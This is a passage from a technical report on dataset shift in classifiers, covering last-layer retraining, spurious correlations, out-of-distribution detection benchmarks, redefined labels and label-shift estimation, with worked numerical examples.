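These results roughly matched those of the best methods that needed group labels for the whole training set. The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious attribute helps predict the class.

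A new last layer cannot use information that the encoder never extracted. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and an object that was harder to recognize in the bottom half. The object determined the class. When the digit matched the class in every training image, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. Retraining the last layer worked well if the object was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. An encoder can apparently fail to learn a difficult feature if a much easier one is always enough to predict the class during training.

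Last-layer retraining also did little against low-level shift. Retraining ResNet-50's last layer on ordinary and repainted ImageNet images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.8% to 40.7%, while training the whole network on the same images raised it to 45.7%. This fits the view that corruption lowers accuracy in large part by degrading the encoder's features.

Later research made the need for balanced data clearer. Some studies had reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the new data was as skewed as the training set, which was puzzling because refitting the weights to the same distribution should give roughly the same weights. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement when the two sets had the same group balance, and large gains when the new set was better balanced.

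They also found that two methods that seemed to work without balanced groups were balancing them indirectly. One gives extra weight to examples on which the original model does badly. In the bird example, the model misclassifies exactly the photographs with mismatched backgrounds, so those photographs would get the extra weight.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) questions whether a better worst-group score means that a model has stopped using unwanted features. In one example, the model classifies images of skin lesions, and the spurious attribute is the presence of a patch. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly. Neither group has a patch, so part of the gain may come from the model predicting "malignant"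 more often.

### New subtypes of a known class

A class can keep its meaning while its members change. For example, a model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to classify a Dalmatian. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) introduced benchmarks for this by grouping ImageNet's classes into broader ones and placing different subtypes in the source and target data. Living-17 has 17 broad classes, such as "bear" and "ape", with four subtypes each. Entity-30 has 30, such as "fruit" and "carnivore", with eight subtypes each.

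This is still a concept-level shift, but it can break a different part of the model. If a body score was trained to recognise waterbirds on examples of gulls and ducks, it may be wrong for a pelican, and changing the weight on that score would not correct the score itself.

To check that the broad classes made visual sense, the researchers showed people source images in two unnamed groups and asked them to sort target images into those groups. On Living-17 and Entity-30, people were equally accurate on old and new subtypes, within the margin of error. On the full tasks, which are harder because they have more than two classes, standard networks' accuracy usually fell by more than 30% on new subtypes. But even in the two-group version, the best network did worse than people on new subtypes, although it had beaten them on the old ones.

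Retraining the last layer on labelled target images recovered only part of the loss. The features therefore partly carry over to new subtypes, but less completely than the bird features in Waterbirds. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest this difference, since fine-tuning the last layer worked best for Waterbirds and CelebA, while fine-tuning a middle block worked best for Living-17 and Entity-30.

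The encoder's original training affects how much accuracy a new last layer can recover. When Santurkar and colleagues started from adversarially trained networks, retraining the last layer on Living-17 brought target accuracy almost up to the initial source accuracy.

### Spurious correlations in vision-language models

CLIP and similar models can classify images without a label predictor trained for the task, but they can still pick up spurious correlations from the image–text pairs they learned from. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 such models with up to 3.6 billion parameters. They used CelebA, which has one spurious attribute, and UrbanCars, which has two. A model tested on UrbanCars has to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light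 or a cow, may be misleading. The table shows how strongly model size and training set size correlated with performance.

| Measure | Correlation with model size | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| CelebA worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Larger models were usually better on ImageNet, but size hardly predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. In comparisons where only size changed, the larger models scored an average of 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. But 12 of the comparisons showed gains and 13 showed losses, so the evidence that size doesn't reliably help is stronger than the evidence that it hurts. Three models with ImageNet scores between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group scores of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

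Larger models may simply be better at using context. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when both the background and the object matched the car, but at only 0.16 when neither did.

The training data seemed to matter more. Models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, but the two sets of models also differed in architecture, which could explain some of it.

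Models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected GPT-4o's wrong answers to such questions and kept the errors that a misleading feature seemed to have caused. For example, a model might see an umbrella and answer that it is raining when the sun is out. They found 124 misleading correlations of this kind and generated more images with and without the misleading feature.

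None of the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, beat random guessing on the original images. The best scored 37.9%, while guessing would give 40.7%. The scores are low partly because the images were chosen for having already fooled GPT-4o. The generated images are a fairer test, although they include only cases where the misleading feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. On generated images with the feature, the models scored between 23% and 51%, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions.

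Fine-tuning one Qwen model on the generated images raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on correlations that were not in its training data. This suggests the model learned to rely less on misleading context in general, although the test set contained only about 25 of the original images. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14%. Context is usually informative, so a model that ignores it loses accuracy, just as the body-only bird classifier is five points less accurate in the source.

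Most methods for finding spurious correlations look for groups of inputs on which a model does badly at a defined task (*SPELUNKA*, 2026). Such groups are harder to find for a general-purpose model, because its developers cannot list in advance every task that people will give it.

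## New classes and redefined labels

In the concept-level shifts above, the correct class was always one of the model's possible outputs, so better weights could in principle have produced it. If someone shows the waterbird classifier a photograph of a drone, the right answer is "neither", which the model cannot give whatever its weights. When a label is redefined, the model can still give the right answer, but that answer is no longer the one it learned for that input.

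A classifier usually converts its class scores f₁, f₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(class k) = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

These probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so the model can't assign any probability to "none of these". It can also give its wrong answer a very high probability. In the earlier example with a single feature z, waterbirds averaged +2, land birds averaged −2, and the probability of a waterbird was 1/(1 + exp(−4z)). A typical waterbird gets a probability of 0.9997. If the drone has z = 6, the model's probability that it is a waterbird is within one ten-billionth of 1, because 6 is further from the boundary than 2.

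### How a detector scores an input

An out-of-distribution detector adds a check to a trained classifier. It computes a score S(x) for each input and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold λ. Many detectors use either the class scores or the features. Three common choices, written so that a higher score means a less familiar input, are:

Maximum softmax probability: S(x) = −maxₖ P(class k)

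Energy: S(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(fₖ)

Mahalanobis distance: S(x) = minₖ (φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)

The first score, the standard baseline, flags inputs the classifier is unsure about. The second, the energy score, depends on the overall size of the class scores. This can help because Wang and colleagues found that images of new classes tend to produce shorter feature vectors than images of known ones. The third measures the distance from the input's features to the nearest class average μₖ. M is the covariance matrix of the training features, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where those features vary a lot.

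The softmax score does not flag the drone at z = 6, but the distance score does, because the drone is four standard deviations from the waterbird average. If the drone had z = 2, both scores would accept it as a perfect waterbird. An unusual but real bird at z = 0 gets a probability of exactly 0.5, so the softmax score would flag it.

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct flags against false alarms as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen new-class input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known-class input, so guessing gives 50%.

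### Why a detector should accept a blurred dog

A blurred photograph of a dog is also unlike the training data, so a detector may flag it. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that it should not, because machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training distribution. One of their tests uses a model trained on a single image bank to look for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The detector should accept chest X-rays from other hospitals and machines, but flag bone X-rays and CT scans for a person to handle.

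Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) add in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering about 40 methods, that flagging every blurred dog throws away answers that may be correct, because a system typically withholds its answer when the detector flags an input. When they counted corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes as acceptable, most detectors' AUROC on similar-looking new classes fell by more than 10 points. The softmax baseline fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

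Suppose a detector in the toy example flags any bird whose z is more than 2 from the nearest class average. It flags 2.3% of clean photographs, and 16.0% after adding the earlier noise, which doubles the standard deviation within each class. The model classifies nearly all of the flagged birds correctly, because their values lie beyond their own class average, away from the boundary. The detector fails to flag almost all of the birds that the noise pushes across the boundary.

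Some researchers, as in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), want detectors to flag changes in appearance too. This is reasonable, because accepting every altered image means accepting many errors. In Zhang's test, the classifier's accuracy on known-class images fell from 76.2% to 54.4% once altered images were included. But a warning that an answer may be wrong serves a different purpose from a warning that a new class has appeared. Only the second is a reason to add a label, and a detector that mixes the two would send someone looking for a new species among blurred photos of known gulls.

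Yang and colleagues tried to remove the effect of appearance from the score. They estimate how likely an image's features are overall, and how likely its style is, using the means and standard deviations in the network's first layer. They then subtract one log-probability from the other:

ln p(content) = ln p(features) − ln p(style)

Yang and colleagues report much better detection on their own three benchmarks. The subtraction is valid only if content and style are independent, but the two can be correlated. Images of forest birds, for example, tend to contain a lot of green.

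### ImageNet-OOD

Many benchmarks take their new classes from a different image collection, so a detector can score well by recognising the collection's look. *ImageNet-OOD* avoids most of this problem by taking its new classes from the same larger collection as the known ones, which are the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Finding classes that were really new was hard. "Frozen dessert" was unsuitable because "ice cream" is already a known class. People cannot reliably tell a viola from a violin in a photograph, and nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is another known class. The researchers spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand and another six checking the images, and ended up with 31,807 images of 637 classes. They left out all living things because ImageNet's biological categories overlap inconsistently, so the dataset is of little use for measuring how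 well a detector would notice a new species of bird.

They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows average AUROC for five of the detectors. The known-class images are ordinary ImageNet photographs in the first two columns of results and corrupted photographs or sketches in the last two, where the new classes come from ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | New classes from another collection | New classes from ImageNet-OOD | Corrupted known classes | Sketched known classes |
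|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| ViM (features and class scores) | 88.9 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B (energy after removing most activations) | 90.1 | 79.5 | 51.5 | 41.8 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 76.0 | 59.3 | 39.7 | 26.3 |

ASH-B beat the baseline by 5.5 points on new classes from another collection but did not beat it on those from ImageNet-OOD, where no detector outscored the baseline by as much as one point. The figures below 50 in the last column mean that the detector usually rated a sketch of a known class as more foreign than a photograph of a new one. The newer detectors made this mistake more often than the baseline.

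Sketches could simply be further from the training data than the new classes are. To control for this, the researchers compared photographs of new classes with artistic renditions of known classes that a separate network placed about equally far from the nearest ImageNet photograph. Energy, ViM and another recent detector, ReAct, still reacted more strongly to the change of style than to the new classes.

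In one example, a photograph of an ostrich was zoomed in, and the classifier still labeled it "ostrich" with 98% confidence. But ViM now rated the photograph as more familiar than only 61.6% of the new-class images, down from 99% before the zoom.

They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so a sound detector should score 50% on everything. The detectors did score 50% on new classes, but they flagged blurred images as foreign and rated noisy ones as familiar. Some of their reaction to appearance therefore does not depend on what a network has learned.

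### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scoring formulas cannot fix the mismatch between what detectors measure and what their users want to know. A detector's user wants to know whether an input came from a different distribution. A feature-based score measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a score based on class probabilities measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Either measurement can disagree with the correct answer to the user's question.

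Training doesn't require a classifier to learn features that would distinguish a new class from the old ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network didn't need features that separate cats from dogs to tell cats from trucks, and its features for the two animals overlapped heavily. Using the Mahalanobis score to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

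Even when useful features exist, a detector cannot identify them. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated the known images from one set of new images raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but those directions worked less well for other sets.

A classifier's uncertainty is also a poor sign that an input belongs to a new class. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so the classifier is reasonably unsure about them, and the probability-based scores barely separated them from images of new classes (AUROC about 60%). When the threshold was set to pass 95% of images from known classes, more than 60% of images from new classes also passed, on average across 14 models. If 50 of every 1,000 inputs belonged to new classes, such a detector would raise about 48 false alarms and catch at most 20 of the 50.

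The usual remedies have their own problems:

- Training the model to be unsure about a set of sample outliers lowered its accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%.
- Adding an "anything else" class works when the new inputs resemble the examples given for it. A model that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles as foreign but failed on hamsters.
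- Bayesian methods and ensembles measure how unsure the training data leave the model about its own weights. This uncertainty shrinks as known-class data accumulate, but new classes do not become any less likely to appear.
- Larger models help, but slowly. Even with the features of a very large vision model, a linear classifier trained on examples of both kinds could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD.

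Modelling the distribution of the inputs directly can fail because a more accurate model of the known inputs can be worse at detecting new ones. Suppose known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and new inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect model of the known inputs scores x as more foreign the further it is from 0 in either direction. Its AUROC is Φ(√2)² + (1 − Φ(√2))², or 85.5%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A badly wrong model, which puts the mean of the known inputs far below 0, scores larger values of x as more foreign and reaches Φ(√2), or 92.1%. The wrong model does better because larger values are more likely to be new, which nobody could learn from the known inputs.

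A text model trained on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset mentioned earlier, accepted over 95% of examples from a similar dataset called SNLI. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but the example is weak because SNLI uses the same three labels. By the standard applied to the blurred dog, the model should accept SNLI examples.

The general argument is sound, but it proves less than the title suggests. It shows that no guarantee is possible that such detectors will notice a new class, but they may still be useful when the new class looks very different.

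Two later papers build on the argument. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector for scanned documents with an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing. The benchmark had labelled memos as new although the model had trained on memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. Removing memos from the training data raised the AUROC to 91.1%, which shows that an apparent detector failure can be a fault in the test.

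But the corrected tests supported Li's main point. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the new class detected it with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted only to the known classes matched that performance. The other paper, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argues against reducing each input to a single number and uses a set of measurements instead.

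### Detection in 2026

Detectors now do well on new classes that look very different from the known ones, but still do badly on similar ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that ViM, a detector applied to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, had an AUROC of 97.2% on nature photographs from iNaturalist but 70.7% on SSB-Hard, a set of new classes chosen to be difficult. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, ViM also accepted 89.6% of the SSB-Hard images. The paper's own method does better on average.

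*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) cites earlier findings that no detector is best on every pair of datasets, and that a rule fitted to one kind of outlier is not guaranteed to work on another. When altered images of known classes count as acceptable, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) finds that its new method performs about as well as similar ones and worse than a version of the older ASH. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes a more promising approach to such images. It checks whether an object's parts fit together, which depends less on appearance but requires a lot of computation.

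Results outside image classification can be worse. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict material properties, and every detector without labelled outliers had a median AUROC within one point of random guessing. That task has no classes, so the result concerns unfamiliar inputs in general.

For vision-language models, it is often unclear what counts as a new class. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that these models learn from open-ended collections that outsiders usually cannot inspect, so nobody can confirm that a category was missing. They instead test common categories that appear in unusual forms or as minor objects in a scene, and find that ten leading models still do notably worse. Under this report's definitions, most of these cases are concept-level shift.

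### When the class changes and the answer does not

An ordinary adversarial perturbation changes the model's answer while the true class stays the same. The reverse can also happen. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this excessive invariance. If o(x) is the class a person would give and D(x) is the model's answer, the two failures are:

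Excessive sensitivity: o(x*) = o(x), but D(x*) ≠ D(x)

Excessive invariance: o(x*) ≠ o(x), but D(x*) = D(x)

To find examples, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into 1,000 class scores and a long list of leftover values that don't affect the classification, and it can reconstruct the image exactly from both. They combined the class scores of one image with the leftover values of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the classifier gave them exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A search on an ordinary network, ResNet-152, produced nearly the same effect.

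This is a fault in the model and can occur without any change to the list of classes or their meanings. But it has the same cause as many missed new classes, because standard training rewards a network for keeping enough information to predict the labels but not for keeping the rest. It also defeats detectors based on class scores, because two images with identical class scores have identical softmax and energy scores, even if they show different things.

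Training a model to ignore small changes can make it more likely to miss changes that alter the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports examples from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Changing 20 pixels could turn a 3 into a 5, but models trained to resist small changes still classified the image as a 3. For one model, a mathematical proof guaranteed that its correct predictions on at least 87% of test images would stay the same if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the model agreed with human judges on only 12% of them.

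The proof was correct, but it assumed that a change of that size never alters the digit. On another set of altered digits, all of which people read differently after the change, an undefended model agreed with the human judges 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a defended model called Binary-ABS.

The size of a change in pixels is a poor measure of its effect on meaning. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always respects the classes is as hard as solving the classification task. Their experiments cover only MNIST, but they show an ImageNet photograph in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is no larger a change than adding noise too faint to see. For the same reason, a detector that has to accept blur and flag new classes cannot simply tolerate all changes up to a fixed size.

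### Dogs, vehicles and a cat

Whether an image belongs to a new class or a new subtype can depend on what a label means. *ImageNet-OOD* describes a model trained only on dogs and vehicles that then receives a photograph of a cat. If the label for the dog images means "dog", the cat belongs to a new class and the model should not answer. If the label has come to mean "animal", the cat is a new subtype, like the unfamiliar bears and apes in the BREEDS benchmarks, and the model should give it the same label as the dogs.

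Only the people who use the label can say which of the two meanings they intend. The training data fit both meanings perfectly, because every animal in them is a dog. A detector cannot tell which is intended either, because the photograph and the model are the same in both cases and so produce the same score. Whatever the threshold, the detector is wrong under one of the two meanings.

ImageNet-OOD excludes any new class that falls within the broadest meaning a known label could have while remaining distinct from the other labels. This is sensible for a benchmark, but a deployed model can still encounter such classes. Its developers can at least write down what each label covers, including borderline cases that never appeared in training.

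The cat photograph can also illustrate a redefined label. Suppose the first class originally meant "dog" and the label's owners later widened it to "animal". The correct answer for the same photograph then changes from "neither" to the first class.

### Redefined labels

Suppose a model sorts posts on a website into "allowed" and "banned" and is right 95% of the time. A revised policy then bans a kind of post that used to be allowed and makes up 4% of the total. If the model labeled 95% of those posts correctly under the old policy, it now labels 5% of them correctly, and its overall accuracy falls to 0.96 × 95% + 0.04 × 5%, or 91.4%.

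No monitor of the inputs can detect this. A detector's score depends only on the post and the model, and neither has changed, so the scores have the same distribution as before. The model is also as confident about the affected posts as it was when its answers were right. Any other statistic computed from unlabelled inputs also keeps the same distribution, as the next section proves.

The inputs may change later as people react to the new rule. Users may reword their posts to get round a new policy, or doctors may order different tests after a diagnostic criterion changes. A monitor might detect these reactions, but they could come late or not at all.

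Formal revisions to a label's definition are easier to catch because they are published. For example, the maintainer of a sepsis model can read the announcement of the move from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3. Informal changes are more dangerous, such as when moderators gradually become stricter while the written policy stays the same. Regularly comparing the model's answers with a sample of new human decisions would reveal this kind of change, but comparing them with old labels would not.

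### Abstaining, relabelling and retraining

When an input belongs to a new class, the immediate remedy is for the model to abstain and pass the input to a person. If similar inputs keep arriving, people can label them, and developers can add the class and retrain the model. A detector that flags likely members of new classes reduces the number of inputs people need to review. It will miss many members of classes that resemble known ones, though, so a random sample of unflagged inputs is worth reviewing too.

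Abstention does little for a redefined label, because the affected inputs don't look unusual. Someone has to relabel the stored examples under the new rule, since retraining on the old labels would only teach the model the old rule again. In the moderation example, relabelling can focus on the kind of post the revision affects, if someone can find those posts.

Some redefinitions need no retraining. If ornithologists merge two species, the probability of the merged species is the sum of the model's probabilities for the original two. Suppose the model gives 0.35 and 0.25 to those two species and 0.40 to a third. Before the merger, the top prediction was the third species. Now it is the merged species, with 0.60. Splitting one species into two is harder because the old labels don't distinguish between the new species.

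When a label is redefined, a model may need new inputs as well as new labels. The Sepsis-3 definition depends on signs of organ dysfunction, so a model that receives only markers of inflammation would need more inputs.

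## Finding out which shift has occurred

A rise in pneumonia, a new scanner and a new definition of the disease can all make the same X-ray model less accurate. Each needs a different repair, so a team has to find out which change occurred before choosing one. Unlabelled inputs can help, but some shifts cannot be detected from them.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

Take two versions of the earlier moderation example. The source data and the distribution of new posts are the same in both, but in one version the policy has changed. A monitor without new labels has n labelled source examples and m unlabelled target inputs. If these are independent, the probability of any particular set of data is

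p_source(x₁, y₁) · … · p_source(xₙ, yₙ) · p_target(x′₁) · … · p_target(x′ₘ)

Every factor is the same under both policies, so anything the monitor computes from the data has the same distribution. A monitor that raises false alarms 5% of the time under the old policy will raise alarms 5% of the time under the new one, however many posts it checks.

Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, calls estimating target class frequencies without target labels ill-posed for this reason. He adds that data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. The invented pneumonia figures show how much the estimate can depend on which shift we assume. In August, 0.1% of patients were ill, and the telltale shadow appeared on 4.1% of all X-rays. Suppose it appears on 7.8% in January. If this is label shift, 5% of patients are now ill. If it is covariate shift,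 a patient with the shadow still has only a 2% chance of being ill, and the overall rate is 0.17%. Both explanations fit the January X-rays equally well. We prefer label shift because we know from medicine that pneumonia causes the shadow.

Richer inputs can sometimes rule out label shift, which requires the target inputs to be a mixture of the source classes in new proportions. If no mixture of the old ill and healthy X-rays matches the January ones, p(x|y) must have changed. Covariate shift is harder to rule out because any new p(x) is compatible with the old p(y|x), as long as the source covers the target inputs.

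### When the old p(y|x) is undefined

If target inputs lie outside the source's support, even the claim that p(y|x) has stayed the same is meaningless for those inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the source distribution puts no constraint on p(y|x) in such a region.

Suppose a model learned to tell cats from dogs using photographs, and 30% of the target images are cartoons, each clearly a cat or a dog. The labels of photographs have not changed. The source distribution contains no cartoons, so it does not determine p(cat|x) for them. Depending on the value someone chooses, the average change in p(cat|x) over the target can be anything from 0 to 0.3. The rule people use to assign labels extends to cartoons, and under that rule a cartoon cat is still a cat, but this can't be checked against the source distribution.

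Chen and Xia repair the definition by comparing labels at nearby points instead of at the same point. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another, to match source inputs with target inputs. The cost of the matching measures covariate shift. A small extra term, which favours spreading the matches out, ensures that there is only one best matching. Conditional shift is then

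average over matched pairs (x_S, x_T) of W₁(p_source(y|x_S), p_target(y|x_T))

where W₁ is a distance between two label distributions. If the labels are certain and any two different classes are a distance of 1 apart, W₁ is 0 when the labels agree and 1 when they differ.

For example, suppose a feature equals 0 for photographs of dogs, 4 for photographs of cats, 1 for cartoons of dogs and 5 for cartoons of cats. Half the photographs and half the cartoons show cats. The matching that changes the feature least pairs dogs with dogs and cats with cats, so the covariate shift is 1 and the conditional shift is 0 (ignoring the extra term).

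The new measure can be misleading when class frequencies change. Suppose the source and target both contain only photographs, but the share of cats rises from 50% in the source to 75% in the target. A quarter of the pairs must then match a source dog with a target cat, so the measured conditional shift is 0.25, even though p(y|x) is unchanged for every photograph.

From the two measures, Chen and Xia derive an upper limit on the target error:

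target error ≤ source error + a · covariate shift + b · conditional shift

Here a depends on how quickly the model's output and loss can change with the input, and b depends on how quickly the loss can change with the label.

They tested this limit on ColoredMNIST, which has 70,000 handwritten digits whose colours shift between domains, and PACS, which has 9,991 images of objects in different styles. They trained some networks in the ordinary way and others with CORAL or MMD, two methods that reduce differences between domains' feature distributions. At regular points during training, they compared each network's error on an unseen domain with the limit calculated from its features. On ColoredMNIST, the limit followed the error well, and networks trained with CORAL or MMD tended to have lower limits and lower errors. On PACS, the limit was looser but still rose and fell with the error within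 each run.

The calculation requires labelled target data, which is enough to measure the target error directly, so the method is more useful for explaining an error than for predicting one. Chen and Xia used it to study why models in a contest to predict the heat stability of enzymes failed on new enzyme families, and they attributed the failure to a large conditional shift. However, their estimate compares individual labels, so random variation in the labels can make the shift look larger than it is.

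### Testing the model's outputs

When the inputs change, a two-sample test can often detect it. It calculates how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. Unlike an out-of-distribution detector, it evaluates a whole batch of inputs, so it can detect a change even if no single input looks strange.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shift on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Tests on raw pixels did poorly with small samples. The best method overall used the class probabilities from an ordinary classifier. For each class, it measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of that class's probability in the source and target data. To limit false alarms to 5%, it divided the significance level by the number of classes. The table shows how often this method detected four of the simulated shifts.

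| Shift | 100 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate rotation, movement and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Some images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |

A shift can be much easier to detect from the model's probabilities than from its predicted classes. In the earlier bird example, the shift wasn't visible in the predicted classes, but the model was 99% confident when the body and background scores agreed and 68% confident when they disagreed. The share of predictions made with 68% confidence rises from 14% to 50% after the shift, and a few hundred photographs would usually be enough to detect that increase.

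A detected shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on objects photographed from one side and tested it on the same objects photographed from the other. Their shift-detection test clearly detected the change, but the model's accuracy did not fall. The test also detected a difference between MNIST's standard training and test sets, apparently because people had drawn the sixes slightly differently.

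To check for harm, they trained a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, then labelled the inputs it most confidently assigned to the target. They report that one label per 100 to 1,000 inputs was enough for a good estimate of target accuracy. However, the most unusual inputs are not a random sample. If a shift affects only a tenth of the inputs, the model's accuracy on that tenth is a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest. Labelling unusual inputs is a good way to find a fault, but a random sample is safer for estimating overall accuracy.

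None of this identifies the type of shift. Noise, new backgrounds and new class frequencies can all change the distribution of the model's outputs.

### Estimating class frequencies, and getting them wrong

If a team is willing to assume label shift, it can estimate the new class frequencies without any new labels. Lipton and colleagues observe that if p(x|y) is unchanged, the model must also make the same mistakes on each class as before. Writing ŷ for the predicted class:

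p_target(ŷ) = Σ_y p_source(ŷ|y) · p_target(y)

Running the model on unlabelled target inputs gives an estimate of p_target(ŷ), the left side of the equations. Held-out labelled source data gives an estimate of the confusion matrix p_source(ŷ|y). Solving the equations then gives p_target(y), provided that every target class occurs in the source and the matrix is invertible. The model may be inaccurate or biased as long as its predictions differ enough between classes.

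With two classes, let π be the share of positive cases in the target. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that the model flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that it flags. Then:

predicted-positive rate = TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)

π = (predicted-positive rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the model has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and it flags 34% of target cases. The estimated share of positive cases is then (0.34 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 20%. This estimate is correct if only the class frequencies have changed.

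Now suppose 20% of cases are positive but a corruption, such as noise from a failing sensor, has raised the FPR to 0.5. The model flags 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 58% of cases. A team that still uses the old FPR calculates (0.58 − 0.2) / 0.7 and concludes that 54% of cases are positive. More data would not correct the mistake. With 1,000 unlabelled cases, the margin of sampling error is only about 4 points either way, so the team would be confident in the wrong figure.

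Adjusting the model to that figure makes it worse. Suppose 20% of the source cases were positive too, so the model needs no adjustment for class frequencies. The team believes the share is now 54%, so it multiplies the odds of "positive" by 4.75 for every case. A case the model had given a 25% chance of being positive now gets 61%, and the model flags it. The corruption had already reduced the share of flagged cases that were truly positive from 53% to 31%, and the adjustment adds more false positives.

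Lipton and colleagues recommend trying their method early, even if the label-shift assumption is false, but the example is a reason to check the assumption first. They also suggest correcting the model only when a test indicates a probable shift. The corruption in the example would trigger such a test too.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* compares this approach with others.

That 2020 paper describes a "soft" confusion matrix, which uses the model's probabilities instead of its predicted labels, and a maximum-likelihood method that also uses the probabilities. Both assume label shift, so the corruption would make their results misleading too.

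A quick check needs no labels. Suppose the team also counts the cases that pass a stricter threshold, where the source TPR was 0.6 and the FPR 0.05. If the corruption has raised that FPR to 0.1, 20% of cases now pass, and the formula gives (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.55, or 27% positive. Under label shift, both thresholds should give the same estimate apart from sampling error. The original threshold gave 54%, so p(x|y) must have changed. Lipton and colleagues propose a more general version, which reweights the source data to the estimated class frequencies and tests whether the result resembles the target inputs.

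### What a small labelled sample adds

A random sample of 100 labelled target cases would reveal the mistake. About 20 would be positive, with a standard error of 4 points, which rules out 54%. The model would flag about 40 of the 80 or so negative cases, compared with the 16 expected from the old FPR. With the new FPR, the formula gives (0.58 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 20%, the correct value.

Such a sample is too small to answer finer questions. With 20 positive cases, the standard error of the TPR is about 7 points, so the team could not reliably tell whether the TPR had fallen from 0.9 to 0.8. Rare classes are even harder to assess, because if 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a random sample of 1,000 contains one case on average.

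With more labels from both distributions, a team can test each factor of p(x,y) separately. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, do this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The total divergence splits in the same two ways as the joint distribution:

KL(x,y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)

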